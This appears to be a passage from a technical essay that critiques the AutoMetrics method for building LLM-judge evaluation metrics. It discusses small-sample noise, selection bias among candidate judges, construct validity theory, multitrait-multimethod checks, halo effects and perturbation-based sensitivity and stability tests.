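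The failure on travel plans is odd because the separate parts did well on the validation plans, where the single-criterion judges that GPT-4o-mini wrote had an average tau of 0.45 and the prompt-optimised judge reached 0.51. Small samples could explain much of the discrepancy. Of the 72 travel plans, 37 went into training, which left 35 for validation and testing together. If Ryan and colleagues divided those evenly, the tau of a metric unrelated to the human ratings would have a standard deviation of about 0.17 on the test plans. That much noise makes the failure less conclusive and the tau of 0.365 with Qwen3-32B much less convincing.

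Product descriptions have the same weakness. At most 43 of the 100 were available for validation and testing, so the standard deviation is at least 0.11.

The correlations for code edits are all low, even though the dataset is large. Haste and other influences that the text doesn't show could have affected programmers' decisions. If programmers accepted few of the suggestions, that could also explain the low correlations, because it would limit how high tau-b can go.

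### The 33.4% improvement

Ryan and colleagues report an improvement of up to 33.4% in Kendall correlation over an LLM judge, and attribute the figure to product descriptions. Their table doesn't support it. The correlation rises from 0.272 to 0.382 with Qwen3-32B, a 40% improvement, and from 0.161 to 0.334 with GPT-4o-mini, a 107% improvement. The version published at ICLR 2026 contains both the figure and the conflicting values, and the package's description repeats the 33.4%.

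The proportional gain was larger on code edits than on product descriptions. Qwen3-32B's tau on code edits rose almost sixfold, from 0.025 to 0.145, but only because the plain judge's scores barely correlated with human ratings. The absolute gain of 0.12 is more informative.

The size of the improvement also depends on the version of tau, which neither the paper nor the package's description specifies. It is probably tau-b, the default in SciPy's *kendalltau*, since the package is written in Python. If so, the two correlations understate AutoMetrics' advantage. The plain judge would then score a liked description above a disliked one at most 64% of the time, counting each tie as half, compared with about 77% for AutoMetrics.

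The plain judge is also a weak opponent on this task, with its one-line prompt and no rated examples.

### Which parts of the system help

A fairer comparison gives every version the same training ratings. Ryan and colleagues ran several such comparisons with Qwen3-32B on validation data, including these:

| Candidates | Metrics kept | Simplified sentences | Chatbot responses | Product descriptions | Code edits | Travel plans |
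|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing metrics only | 5 | 0.238 | 0.376 | 0.389 | 0.155 | 0.258 |
| Generated judges only | 5 | 0.276 | 0.308 | 0.503 | 0.132 | 0.433 |
| Both | 5 | 0.275 | 0.387 | 0.474 | 0.152 | 0.329 |
| Both | 1 | 0.232 | 0.393 | 0.353 | 0.145 | 0.356 |

Generated judges do best without existing metrics on product descriptions and travel plans, the two datasets with the fewest training ratings. Adding existing metrics lowers tau by 0.03 and 0.10, respectively. Ryan and colleagues suggest that existing metrics are noisy predictors on unfamiliar tasks and can correlate with a small training set by chance. Existing metrics help a lot on chatbot responses, where there is plenty of data and the bank contains reward models trained for the purpose.

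Combining five metrics protects a team from relying on one bad judge, but it does not always improve the correlation with human ratings. A single metric does slightly better on chatbot responses and travel plans, and slightly worse on code edits. On product descriptions, using five raises tau from 0.35 to 0.47 and narrows the interval over runs from ±0.23 to ±0.03.

Ryan and colleagues also tried keeping 3, 10 and 20 metrics. No number worked best overall. They chose 5 as a compromise between cost and stability, although it was not the best on any dataset. Giving the retrieval step full documents instead of one-sentence descriptions helped on all five datasets, but by 0.01 or less on three.

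In the 25 Qwen3-32B runs that produced the main results, 103 of the 125 selected metrics were generated, and 20 of the other 22 were reward models. Most of MetricBank therefore goes unused, and Ryan and colleagues conclude that a future version could consist almost entirely of generated judges and a few reward models.

The selected criteria can differ widely between runs. The paper shows two metrics for product descriptions, both built from the EvalGen data. One contains the criteria for prohibited content, tone and search keywords described at the start. The other rewards correct formatting, a strong call to action, good use of customer reviews and no mention of weaknesses. Both also contain an example-based judge, but their stated criteria overlap mainly in the rule against mentioning weaknesses. A writer could therefore draw quite different advice from two metrics with similar correlations.

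### Why performance levels off near 80 ratings

To find out how many ratings AutoMetrics needs, Ryan and colleagues trained it on between 5 and 160 simplified sentences, and on up to 640 chatbot responses and code edits. On all three datasets, the average correlation levelled off at about 80 training ratings. With fewer ratings, results varied widely between runs.

The way PLS sets the weights helps explain the plateau. In the travel metric, the largest of the five weights is only about 20% bigger than the smallest, so the metric is close to a plain average. Once there are enough ratings to identify five decent candidates, better estimates of their correlations barely change the result. The model also proposes the same 17 judges whether it has 80 ratings or 640, so more ratings can't select a criterion outside that set.

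The figure of 80 ratings applies to this system on these three datasets, and it covers only training. A team also needs ratings to test the metric, so if it wants 50 for testing, it has to collect 130. The rated descriptions must also vary, because 80 ratings of nearly identical descriptions contain little information about anything else.

### Changing the judge model

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B date from 2024 and 2025 and are now far behind the best models, so the correlations show how the method performs with weak judges. A better judge would probably raise many of them, but AutoMetrics' advantage might shrink. The plain judge does better with Qwen3-32B than with GPT-4o-mini on four of the five tasks, and on the first three AutoMetrics' lead is smaller with Qwen3-32B. For chatbot responses, the lead falls from 0.065 to 0.008.

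Human ratings should remain useful for tasks whose instructions don't define a good response. The instructions for rating chatbot responses describe helpfulness in detail, so a strong model may need nothing more. But even a very capable model can't tell from the question "Is this response good or bad?" what a particular shop wants.

A team can't get the benefit of a new model simply by switching to it, because metrics built with one model do worse with another. Ryan and colleagues give no figures for the drop. The choice of examples, the optimised prompt and the weights all depend on how the original model scored the training outputs. A new model may give lower scores on one criterion or apply another differently. Ryan and colleagues recommend rebuilding the metric for each new model, so a team should keep its ratings and the outputs that were rated. It also needs new test ratings if it used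 the old ones to choose between models.

### The best of many useless candidates

Suppose a system has 37 training ratings, as AutoMetrics did for travel plans, and 30 candidate metrics that are unrelated to the ratings and to one another. Each metric's correlation with the ratings varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√36, or 0.17. Any one candidate is unlikely to correlate strongly with the ratings by chance, but the system keeps the strongest of the 30, which is more likely to.

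In half of all such cases, at least one candidate will have a correlation stronger than some level c. Each candidate must then have a 0.977 chance of staying below c, because 0.977 multiplied by itself 30 times is about 0.5. A useless metric therefore exceeds c, in either direction, only 2.3% of the time. With 37 ratings, c is 0.37. The table gives c for other numbers of ratings, assuming roughly normal scores.

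| Training ratings | Typical strongest correlation among 30 useless candidates |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.51 |
| 37 | 0.37 |
| 57 | 0.30 |
| 80 | 0.25 |
| 640 | 0.09 |

These are Pearson correlations, which PLS uses. For 37 ratings, the equivalent tau is about 0.25, higher than many of the real results above.

Combining the best candidates inflates the spurious correlation further. If the system chose the five strongest of the 30 and weighted each by its correlation, with negative weights allowed, the sum would typically correlate with the 37 training ratings at nearly 0.6, even though its true correlation with new ratings would be 0.

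Some real candidates are useful, and they are not independent of each other. If the scores of 30 judges mostly reflect the same overall impression, the judges behave like a much smaller number of independent ones. Ten independent candidates, for example, would give 0.30 instead of 0.37. Leaving out the bank cuts the candidates from 30 to 17, which lowers the figure only to 0.34. Generated judges therefore probably help on small datasets more because they are better candidates than because there are fewer of them.

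A significance test does little to rule out a chance correlation if it doesn't account for the metric having been chosen from many candidates. AutoMetrics adds a warning to its report when the p-value of the metric's correlation with the ratings is above 0.05. If a team calculated that p-value on its training ratings, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of 30 independent, useless candidates would pass.

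A team can measure overfitting on its own data by shuffling the ratings among the outputs and repeating the selection and weighting. Any correlation that remains is due to chance. The candidates' scores don't change, so even a thousand repetitions need no further model calls. If the real ratings give a training correlation of 0.55 and shuffled ones often give 0.5, the 0.55 is almost no evidence that the metric predicts human ratings. This test doesn't detect overfitting in the criteria themselves, because the model wrote them after seeing the real ratings.

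### What held-out ratings can and cannot show

Held-out ratings remove the bias because they play no part in building the metric. They must be kept out of every step that uses ratings, including writing the criteria. Suppose the shop's team lets a model read all 80 votes, chooses the five best judges, and only then sets aside 20 votes to test the weights. Those 20 votes have already influenced which judges were chosen, so even useless judges among the five will tend to agree with them.

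Related outputs must stay on the same side of the train-test split. For the airline task, Ryan and colleagues trained on eight attempts at each of 25 tasks and tested on 25 different tasks. If they had divided the 200 attempts at random, nearly every test attempt would have had other attempts at the same task in the training data.

A team with few ratings can use cross-validation. It divides the 80 votes into five groups, builds a metric from four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test set. Every vote is then used for testing, but the team has to generate new criteria each time and ends up with five different metrics. Their average correlation measures how well the procedure works, and is a less direct measure of the final metric, which the team builds from all 80 votes.

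Held-out ratings usually come from the same source as the training ratings, so a metric fitted to quirks of that source would do equally well on them. The EvalGen descriptions, for example, all came from one model and had the same two graders. Testing the metric on another model's descriptions, graded by other people, would expose such quirks.

Even a high correlation on new data would not show what each part of the metric measures. To earn a 5 on the travel metric's local-culture rubric, a plan needs at least five local experiences, three detailed food suggestions and three links. Such a plan is also likely to be long and specific, and travellers may have rated it highly for those reasons alone. The rubric would then predict their ratings well on held-out plans even if they did not care about local culture.

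## Construct validity: whether a score follows the quality it is named for

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for attributes such as anxiety, which had no accepted standard to compare a test with. They still disagree about what it requires, and the disagreement affects what a team would have to do before trusting that a generated metric named "helpfulness" measures helpfulness.

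### Four accounts of construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the classic account, describes a construct as getting its meaning from a network of predicted relations with other constructs and with things people can observe. Their example is a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without interpreting what it measures. Claiming that it measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because it might measure academic ambition instead. A correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and negligible correlations with social class and career aims, would favour the anxiety interpretation.

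For a helpfulness metric, the team would have to state in advance what else should be true of high-scoring responses. They might predict that users need fewer follow-up questions to finish their task, that experts find fewer missing steps, and that flattery doesn't affect the score. If a prediction fails, the problem may be the metric, the other measure or the team's idea of helpfulness. The people who use the metric also have to accept roughly the same network of predictions. Someone who thinks helpfulness includes talking a user out of a bad plan won't be convinced by evidence that the metric rewards following instructions. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have tested such networks, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

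Cronbach and Meehl doubt that a single coefficient can usually express construct validity, but they show how to put rough bounds on it. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, perhaps at least 36% is relevant, so the relevant share lies between 36% and 84%. A team could use the correlation between a helpfulness score and word count in the same way as the arithmetic correlation, but only if it were sure that length adds nothing to helpfulness.

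Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this reasoning into a routine check. They ask for convergent evidence, which is agreement with a different method of measuring the same trait, and discriminant evidence, which is weaker agreement with measures of other traits. They would reject a helpfulness metric that correlated as strongly with politeness ratings as with helpfulness ratings, however high both correlations were.

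In *Validity*, Messick (1987) argued that construct validity is the only kind of validity. On this view, agreement with human ratings is one piece of evidence about what a score means, along with what the criteria cover and everything else the team knows. In a later essay, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he objected that the traditional division into content, criterion and construct validity leaves out the social consequences of using a score. He would therefore also ask what happens once a helpfulness metric is in use, for example whether a chatbot rewarded for high scores starts to flatter people.

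*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets two conditions for validity. The attribute must exist, and variations in it must cause variations in the scores. A team using an LLM judge to score helpfulness would have to explain how a response's helpfulness affects the score, and test whether edits that change the helpfulness also change the score. It would also have to ask whether helpfulness is a single attribute. A proof that helps a mathematician may be useless to a schoolchild, so a metric might be valid for helpfulness to one kind of user even if general helpfulness doesn't exist.

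A metric can be valid on one account and invalid on another. Suppose that in all the data anyone has collected, longer responses are more helpful. A metric that only counts words would show the correlations that the network predicts, and Cronbach and Meehl would have no grounds to reject it until someone found short, helpful responses. On the causal account it was never valid, because length produced the scores. The accounts also differ on whether a metric's consequences affect its validity. If a team trained a chatbot with an accurate helpfulness score and people came to depend on the chatbot, Messick would consider that harm in judging validity. For Borsboom and colleagues, the metric would still measure helpfulness, and the harm would be a separate reason not to use it.

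### The same ideas in machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach brought this vocabulary to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). In Chehbouni and colleagues' summary of the framework, construct validity is a matter of degree, depends on context and has seven aspects. Four are content, convergent, discriminant and predictive validity. The others are face validity (the scores look plausible), hypothesis validity (the scores support what people already know about the construct) and consequential validity (the effects of using the scores). A helpfulness metric that ranked a chatbot from 2023 above a current one would have poor hypothesis validity, even if it agreed fairly well with ratings of individual responses.

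Chehbouni and colleagues use these aspects to question four assumptions they find in widely cited papers on LLM judges: that judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap. The evidence for the first is mostly agreement with ratings of doubtful quality. For the second, researchers often cite the judge's written explanations. The studies that Chehbouni and colleagues review test whether these explanations are coherent or stable, but none tests whether they reflect how the judge reached its score, so the explanations support only face validity.

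Scaling causes problems when developers use related models to write training data and to judge the trained model. Judges tend to favour text from their own model family, and training on text from a related model strengthens this bias, so scores can rise without any gain in quality. Chehbouni and colleagues also count lost work for human annotators and the energy that judges consume as problems of consequential validity. This is the weakest part of their argument if validity concerns what a score measures, since an expensive or socially harmful judge could still measure helpfulness perfectly. Their position paper also relies on a selective review, so it shows how judges can fail but not how often.

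### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske's check needs at least two traits and two methods. With only one method, nobody can tell whether two scores agree because the traits are related or because the same method produced both. Suppose people rate a set of product descriptions for coherence and for factual accuracy, and an LLM judge scores the same descriptions for both. In this invented matrix, the figures in parentheses are reliabilities and the rest are correlations:

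| | Human coherence | Human accuracy | Judge coherence | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coherence | (0.80) | | | |
| Human accuracy | 0.35 | (0.82) | | |
| Judge coherence | 0.62 | 0.24 | (0.90) | |
| Judge accuracy | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.38 | (0.91) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. People and the judge must agree on each trait. They do, at 0.62 for coherence and 0.65 for accuracy.
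2. Those correlations must be higher than the ones between different traits measured by different methods, here 0.24 and 0.22.
3. They must also be higher than the ones between different traits measured by the same method, here 0.35 for people and 0.38 for the judge.
4. The traits must be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them. Two traits have only one correlation between them, so testing this properly takes a third trait.

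The judge passes the first three. Now suppose a different judge scores the same descriptions:

| | Human coherence | Human accuracy | Judge coherence | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coherence | (0.80) | | | |
| Human accuracy | 0.35 | (0.82) | | |
| Judge coherence | 0.50 | 0.42 | (0.90) | |
| Judge accuracy | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.85 | (0.91) |

This judge's two scores agree with each other at 0.85, far more than either agrees with human ratings, so they are close to being a single score reported twice. A team that reported only criterion validity would publish the 0.50 and the 0.52, and readers would take them for moderate success on two separate criteria. With 80 descriptions, the team couldn't be confident that the judge's coherence score follows human coherence (0.50) better than human accuracy (0.42).

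The failure matters most when someone uses the difference between the scores, for example to decide whether a description needs rewriting or fact-checking. If all four sets of scores have the same spread, the judge's difference and the human difference correlate at

(v₁ + v₂ − c₁ − c₂) / (2 × √((1 − h)(1 − j)))

where v₁ and v₂ are the correlations between people and the judge on the same trait, c₁ and c₂ are those on different traits, h is the correlation between the two human ratings, and j is the correlation between the judge's two scores. The result is 0.64 for the first judge and only 0.26 for the second.

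Noisy human ratings can make a good judge fail the third requirement. Suppose the true correlation between coherence and accuracy across the descriptions is 0.8, and the judge measures each with only random error, at a reliability of 0.9. Its two scores will correlate at 0.72 with each other, but neither can correlate above 0.67 with ratings from a single human whose reliability is 0.5. Teams should therefore correct the correlations for unreliability with Spearman's formula before comparing them. The second judge above still fails after this correction, because its two scores correlate at 0.94 with each other and at about 0.6 with human ratings.

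### Whether judges keep criteria apart

People also have trouble rating traits separately. Campbell and Fiske trace this observation to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in 1920 found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voices correlated at 0.63, which he thought too high to be the true correlation. He called this the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences ratings of particular traits. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalyse, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while ratings of each trait correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16.

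Hu and colleagues asked the same question about LLM judges in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) and found, as mentioned earlier, that judges confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, Feuer and colleagues confirmed this and found that judges give some criteria much more weight than others. Both studies used judges that are now far behind the best models, so they are better evidence that the confusion can happen than of how common it is today.

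A newer study has a striking result but a tiny sample. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five models interpret 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers, writing one sentence on what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all the sentences using ready-made criteria from Amazon's Bedrock service. People rated 60 of them, 12 from each model. The researchers then averaged the scores for each model and computed Spearman correlations across the five models:

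| Human rating | Judge's coherence | Judge's faithfulness | Judge's correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of interpretation | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Preservation of nuance | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coherence | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The judge's coherence score correlated more strongly with human ratings of nuance (0.67) than with human ratings of coherence (0.36). Its faithfulness and correctness scores, however, followed human coherence ratings closely. This pattern would be a clear failure of discriminant validity if the correlations were reliable, but each is based on only five models, and neither the 0.67 nor the 0.36 is statistically significant. The judge's average coherence scores were also nearly all at the maximum. Command R+ averaged 4.997 out of 5 and Llama 4 Scout 4.994, a difference of about two points in total over 712 sentences. If those two models had swapped places, the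 correlation with human coherence would have been 0.67 instead of 0.36.

The scores for individual sentences are more informative. The judge gave the top mark for coherence to 59 of the 60 sentences that people rated, and its explanations suggest that it gave full marks to anything without a contradiction. A score that hardly varies can't measure differences in coherence.

Faithfulness scores did vary, and the largest disagreements between the judge and people show why. When an interviewer said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this an average of 4.89 out of 5 across their three criteria, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the interviewer hadn't explicitly said so. Han, Shin and colleagues chose such cases because they were extreme, so the examples don't show how often these disagreements happen. The judge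 isn't clearly at fault, because Bedrock defines faithfulness as staying grounded in the context without unsupported information, and a strict reader could mark down an inferred emotion under that definition. The people were instead rating how well each sentence captured what the speaker meant.

AutoMetrics gives each generated criterion to a separate judge, so one score can't directly influence the next. This removes one source of the halo effect, but every judge still receives the whole text, so a polished description may raise the accuracy score as much as the style score.

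### Judges that agree because they share habits

Shared method variance is agreement between scores that comes from the scoring method rather than from what the scores measure. It can easily arise among LLM judges because they are trained on overlapping text and often receive the same prompt. Suppose 40% of the variation in each judge's scores comes from real quality, 40% from a bias that all the judges share, such as favoring confident prose, and 20% from independent noise. Two judges will correlate at 0.80, but each will correlate with quality at only 0.63. Averaging ten judges removes most of the noise and raises the correlation with quality to 0.70, but adding more judges cannot raise it above 0.71. If each judge's bias were independent of the others, two judges would correlate at only 0.40, but the average of ten would correlate with quality at 0.93.

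Campbell and Fiske treat reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with other cases falling in between. Agreement between two LLM judges with the same prompt is therefore closer to reliability, while agreement between a judge and a person, or between a judge and sales figures, is closer to validity.

Even before LLM judges became common, automatic metrics agreed more with one another than with human ratings. *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (Colombo, Peyrard et al., 2023) compared how metrics such as BLEU and BERTScore, but not metrics based on GPT models, ranked systems on nine datasets covering dialogue, image captions, summaries and translation. Converted from the paper's distance measure to Kendall's tau, the average agreement was 0.60 between two automatic metrics and 0.30 between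 an automatic metric and a human rating. Even the predictions of a model trained to estimate human ratings from all the automatic metrics together rarely had a correlation above 0.4 with those ratings. Colombo and colleagues therefore want new metrics to differ from existing ones as well as agree with human ratings.

Human ratings of different qualities, such as readability and content, agreed even more closely, at 0.68. Colombo and colleagues suggest that good systems tend to be good at everything. A halo effect, where a rater's overall impression influences every rating, would produce the same figure, so the fact that people can predict one another's ratings doesn't prove they were judging the right qualities.

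High agreement between LLM judges can also come from an easy test set. In *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), three judges from different developers scored five small models' answers to 1,000 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, as well as the same questions paired with answers to other questions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.898 for relevance and 0.853 for faithfulness to the views in the human replies.

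Half of the scored items were mismatched, however, and the judges gave those about 1.2 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.1 to 4.6 for the real answers. By a rough calculation from the published averages and effect sizes, two judges would correlate at about 0.85 on relevance and about 0.70 on faithfulness even if they did not agree at all about which of the real answers were better. The pooled figure therefore mainly shows that the judges can spot an answer to the wrong question. Krishnappa and colleagues did have a reason to pool the two kinds of item, since scores that bunch together lower alpha even when judges largely agree.

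The judges barely separated the five models on faithfulness. They separated them somewhat better on relevance, where models that wrote longer answers scored higher. The judges may share a tendency to favor longer answers, or the higher scores may be correct, because the prompt asked how completely each answer addressed the question. Krishnappa and colleagues had no human ratings of the answers that could show which explanation is right.

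*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used human grades to test whether an LLM judge rewarded analyses of German legal cases merely for sounding like the reference solution. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each analysis by comparing it with that solution. Three reviewers had graded each of 45 analyses without knowing who or what wrote it. The researchers subtracted the average human grade from the judge's score and correlated the difference with three measures of wording overlap. A preference for the reference's wording should have made these correlations positive, but they ranged from −0.43 to −0.54.

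Much of this comes from subtracting the human grades from the judge's scores. Human grades correlated with BLEU, one of the overlap measures, at 0.70, and with the judge's scores at 0.76. If the judge's scores were related to overlap only through the quality that people see, they would correlate with BLEU at 0.76 × 0.70 = 0.53. Because this is lower than the 0.70 for human grades, the difference between the judge's scores and the human grades would correlate negatively with BLEU. The correlation would be −0.24 if the scores and grades were equally spread, and −0.42 if the judge's scores were spread 20% less widely. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against a strong preference for the reference's wording, but weak evidence that the judge marks such wording down. Nagl and colleagues interpret only the direction of these correlations because the sample is so small.

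*BenGER* also shows how judges can agree with one another while all agreeing less with people. Six judges ranked the 12 AI systems in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 between the main judge and the others. Yet on the alternative annotator test, which asks whether a judge could replace a human reviewer, all six did worse on LLM-written analyses than on human-written ones. Nagl and colleagues take the common drop as a sign that no judge was favouring its own model family. That reading is fair, but the drop is uncertain because there were only 15 LLM-written analyses. If it is real, a team that checked the judges only against one another would have missed it.

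### A measure of one construct or a predictor of ratings

A team can call AutoMetrics' weighted total "helpfulness", but the fitting uses only the ratings, so the name needs its own defence.

The best case for calling the total a predictor is that the shop only needs prediction. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as a block test predicts something the employer cares about. If the shop wants to know which descriptions its colleagues would approve, a well-tested correlation on similar descriptions is enough. It doesn't matter that two runs of AutoMetrics can produce quite different criteria, or that a criterion called "local culture" might actually reward detail.

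This reading also explains weights that would be strange in a measure, such as the negative weight on preserved meaning in the metric for simplified sentences. Cronbach and Meehl allow a measure to contain negative items if they are irrelevant to the construct and cancel out an unwanted influence, but preserved meaning is relevant to a good simplification. AutoMetrics also couldn't select items for their cancelling effect, because an item that is useful only for cancelling may have no correlation with the ratings, and its weight would then be zero.

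The best argument for calling the total a measure is that a measure can become more trustworthy than the judgements that first supported it. Cronbach and Meehl call this the bootstraps effect. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of warmth, and now they trust the readings more. Psychologists likewise first valued the early Binet intelligence test for agreeing with teachers' judgements and later trusted it over them. A generated metric could also start from 80 rough votes and become a better guide to quality than the voters. Its five parts may each capture quality imperfectly, with errors that partly cancel in the sum. And because AutoMetrics often gives the parts similar weights, the total is more like an ordinary test score than a formula tuned to one set of raters.

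But the thermometer had more than a correlation to support it. Different observers got the same readings, the readings made other regularities clearer (samples of the same material melted at nearly the same temperature), and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands. Similar evidence for a product metric would be that it predicts returns or complaints better than the votes do. Measuring agreement with the votes can't provide this evidence, because it counts every departure from them as an error.

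A team can also compare two metrics from separate runs. If both measure the same quality, they should agree on new descriptions about as closely as their reliabilities allow, like two versions of an exam. Agreement with the ratings doesn't guarantee this, because two metrics that each correlate with the ratings at 0.5 could correlate with each other anywhere from −0.5 to 1. If they correlate at only 0.3 despite being reliable, they largely measure different things that each predict the ratings, and at most one can be called a measure of the named quality without qualification.

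Halo effects weaken both readings. If k criteria each correlate with the ratings at r and with one another at c, their average correlates with the ratings at

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

If five criteria each have an r of 0.4 and correlate with one another at 0.3, their average has an r of 0.60. If they correlate with one another at 0.85, like the second judge's scores in the worked example, the average has an r of only 0.43. In that case, the five criteria provide little more than one kind of information, despite their different names.

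High correlations between criteria support a metric only if the construct is a single overall quality. A team might instead define helpfulness as a combination of separate things, much as a price index combines rent and food. The parts then needn't be related, but someone has to decide how much each one matters. Fitting weights to ratings doesn't replace that decision, because the fitted weights also depend on how much the outputs happened to vary. If every description in the sample is accurate, accuracy gets almost no weight, even if the shop's customers care about it a lot.

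Without such evidence or decisions, the total is more accurately described as a "predictor of these raters' votes." It can be used to rank new descriptions that resemble the old ones. But telling a writer that a description scored badly on "tone and voice" makes a claim about one component, which a correlation between the total and the votes barely supports. Checking that claim requires a matrix like the ones above, with tone as one of the traits.

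## Perturbation tests: worse outputs and equivalent outputs

A perturbation test changes an output in a known way and checks whether its score responds as it should. In the earlier check on the tone score, for example, the score should fall when someone flattens the style and stay about the same after a harmless change. Because the edit determines the right response, the shop's team can run the test without collecting new ratings.

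The test can also show what causes a score to change, which a correlation can't. Two descriptions that differ in tone usually differ in length, product and accuracy too, so a correlation between tone and score could be due to any of these differences. An edited description differs from the original only in what the editor changed, so any change in the score must come from the edit or from random variation in the judge. This is the kind of causal evidence that Borsboom and colleagues require.

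Perturbation testing came to language processing from software testing. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished invariance tests, in which an edit should leave a model's answer unchanged, from directional tests, in which it should change the answer in a particular way. Sai and colleagues applied such tests to automatic metrics in 2021. Each of their templates damaged one quality of a text, such as its coverage of the source, and existing metrics often failed to respond correctly. In 2024, Doddapaneni and colleagues gave five LLM judges 2,400 deliberately damaged answers. On average, the judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time, though those models are now old.

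### Sensitivity and stability in AutoMetrics

Ryan and colleagues test the construct validity of AutoMetrics with two measures:

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1[s_worse < s_orig]

stability = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |s_orig − s_same|

N is the number of outputs. For each output, s_orig is the normalised score of the original, s_worse the score of a deliberately damaged version, and s_same the score of a version that should be equally good. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a metric gives a product description 0.8, a damaged version 0.5 and a paraphrase 0.7. The damaged version counts as a success for sensitivity, and the paraphrase's shift of 0.1 gives a stability of 0.9.

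A language model makes the edits. To damage outputs, it reads the task description, the quality to damage and some examples, then proposes one to three general strategies. Given a second prompt, the model applies each strategy to an output at either "subtle" or "obvious" strength. For the equivalent versions, the model must change the text while preserving the quality in question. The paper describes these changes as a fixed, hand-crafted set that includes rephrasing, reordering and synonyms, but the published prompt lists them only as examples and lets the model choose.

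Ryan and colleagues ran 30 trials, using simplified sentences, chatbot responses and travel plans. AutoMetrics gave the worsened version of an output a lower score in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for random scores. Even if the 81.0% came from only 30 independent cases, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 64% to 91%, which is still above 50%. AutoMetrics' scores for equivalent outputs were also more stable than the random baseline on all three datasets. The plain LLM judge and DnA-Eval also did well on these tests, so the results support LLM judges in general more than AutoMetrics in particular.

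To check the edits, a colleague from outside the project rated 150 simplified sentences: 30 originals, 30 supposedly equivalent versions and 90 damaged ones. The colleague's ratings had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a stability of 0.80. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the edits worked as intended, which is fair for most of the damaged versions, although about one in six did not get a lower rating than the original.

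The evidence for the equivalent versions is weaker. The ratings ran up to 100. If they were divided by 100, a stability of 0.80 means supposedly equivalent sentences differed by 20 points on average. The edits may have changed the quality, or the rater may have been inconsistent. Having the same person rate some sentences twice would help separate the two explanations.

### How a poor metric can pass both tests

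Here are four invented metrics scoring the same description and its two edited versions:

| Metric | Original | Damaged | Equivalent | Sensitivity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Ordinary, divided by ten | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowers the score after any edit | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.99 |

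A constant metric is perfectly stable but useless, so stability is uninformative without sensitivity. Dividing every score by ten raises stability from 0.90 to 0.99 and leaves sensitivity unchanged, but doesn't improve the metric.

Normalising the scores can undo this compression, depending on the method. Dividing each metric's scores by their standard deviation makes the first two metrics identical. But if the researchers only convert the official scale to a range of 0 to 1, a judge that gives nearly everything a 4 or a 5 will still look stable. Ryan and colleagues call the scores "normalized" in their definitions but don't give the method.

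The last metric in the table is the most worrying because it scores almost perfectly on both measures but doesn't distinguish a damaged description from an equivalent one. It passes because sensitivity counts any drop, however small, while stability ignores small changes. A real metric could behave this way if it gave short texts slightly higher scores and the model making the edits tended to lengthen them. Every edited version would then score slightly lower, whether or not its quality had changed.

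Beating a random baseline on stability doesn't solve the problem, because a metric can do so merely by using less of the scale. Two random draws from a normal distribution differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so random scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 have a stability of 0.77, while those with a standard deviation of 0.1 have a stability of 0.89.

Unchanged texts can inflate stability too. The prompt for equivalent versions includes an instruction to return the original if any change would harm the quality being measured. If the model returns 10 of 30 outputs unchanged and the metric's score moves by 0.15 on average for the other 20, stability would be 0.90 overall but 0.85 on the edited texts.

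A team can avoid most of these problems with the data it already has by checking, for each output, whether the damaged version lost more than the equivalent one. Compression doesn't affect this comparison. With ties counted as half, the constant metric and the one that lowers the score after any edit would both get 50%, which correctly shows that neither can tell the two kinds of edit apart. The team should leave out any equivalent version that is identical to the original.

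### Crude edits and separate criteria

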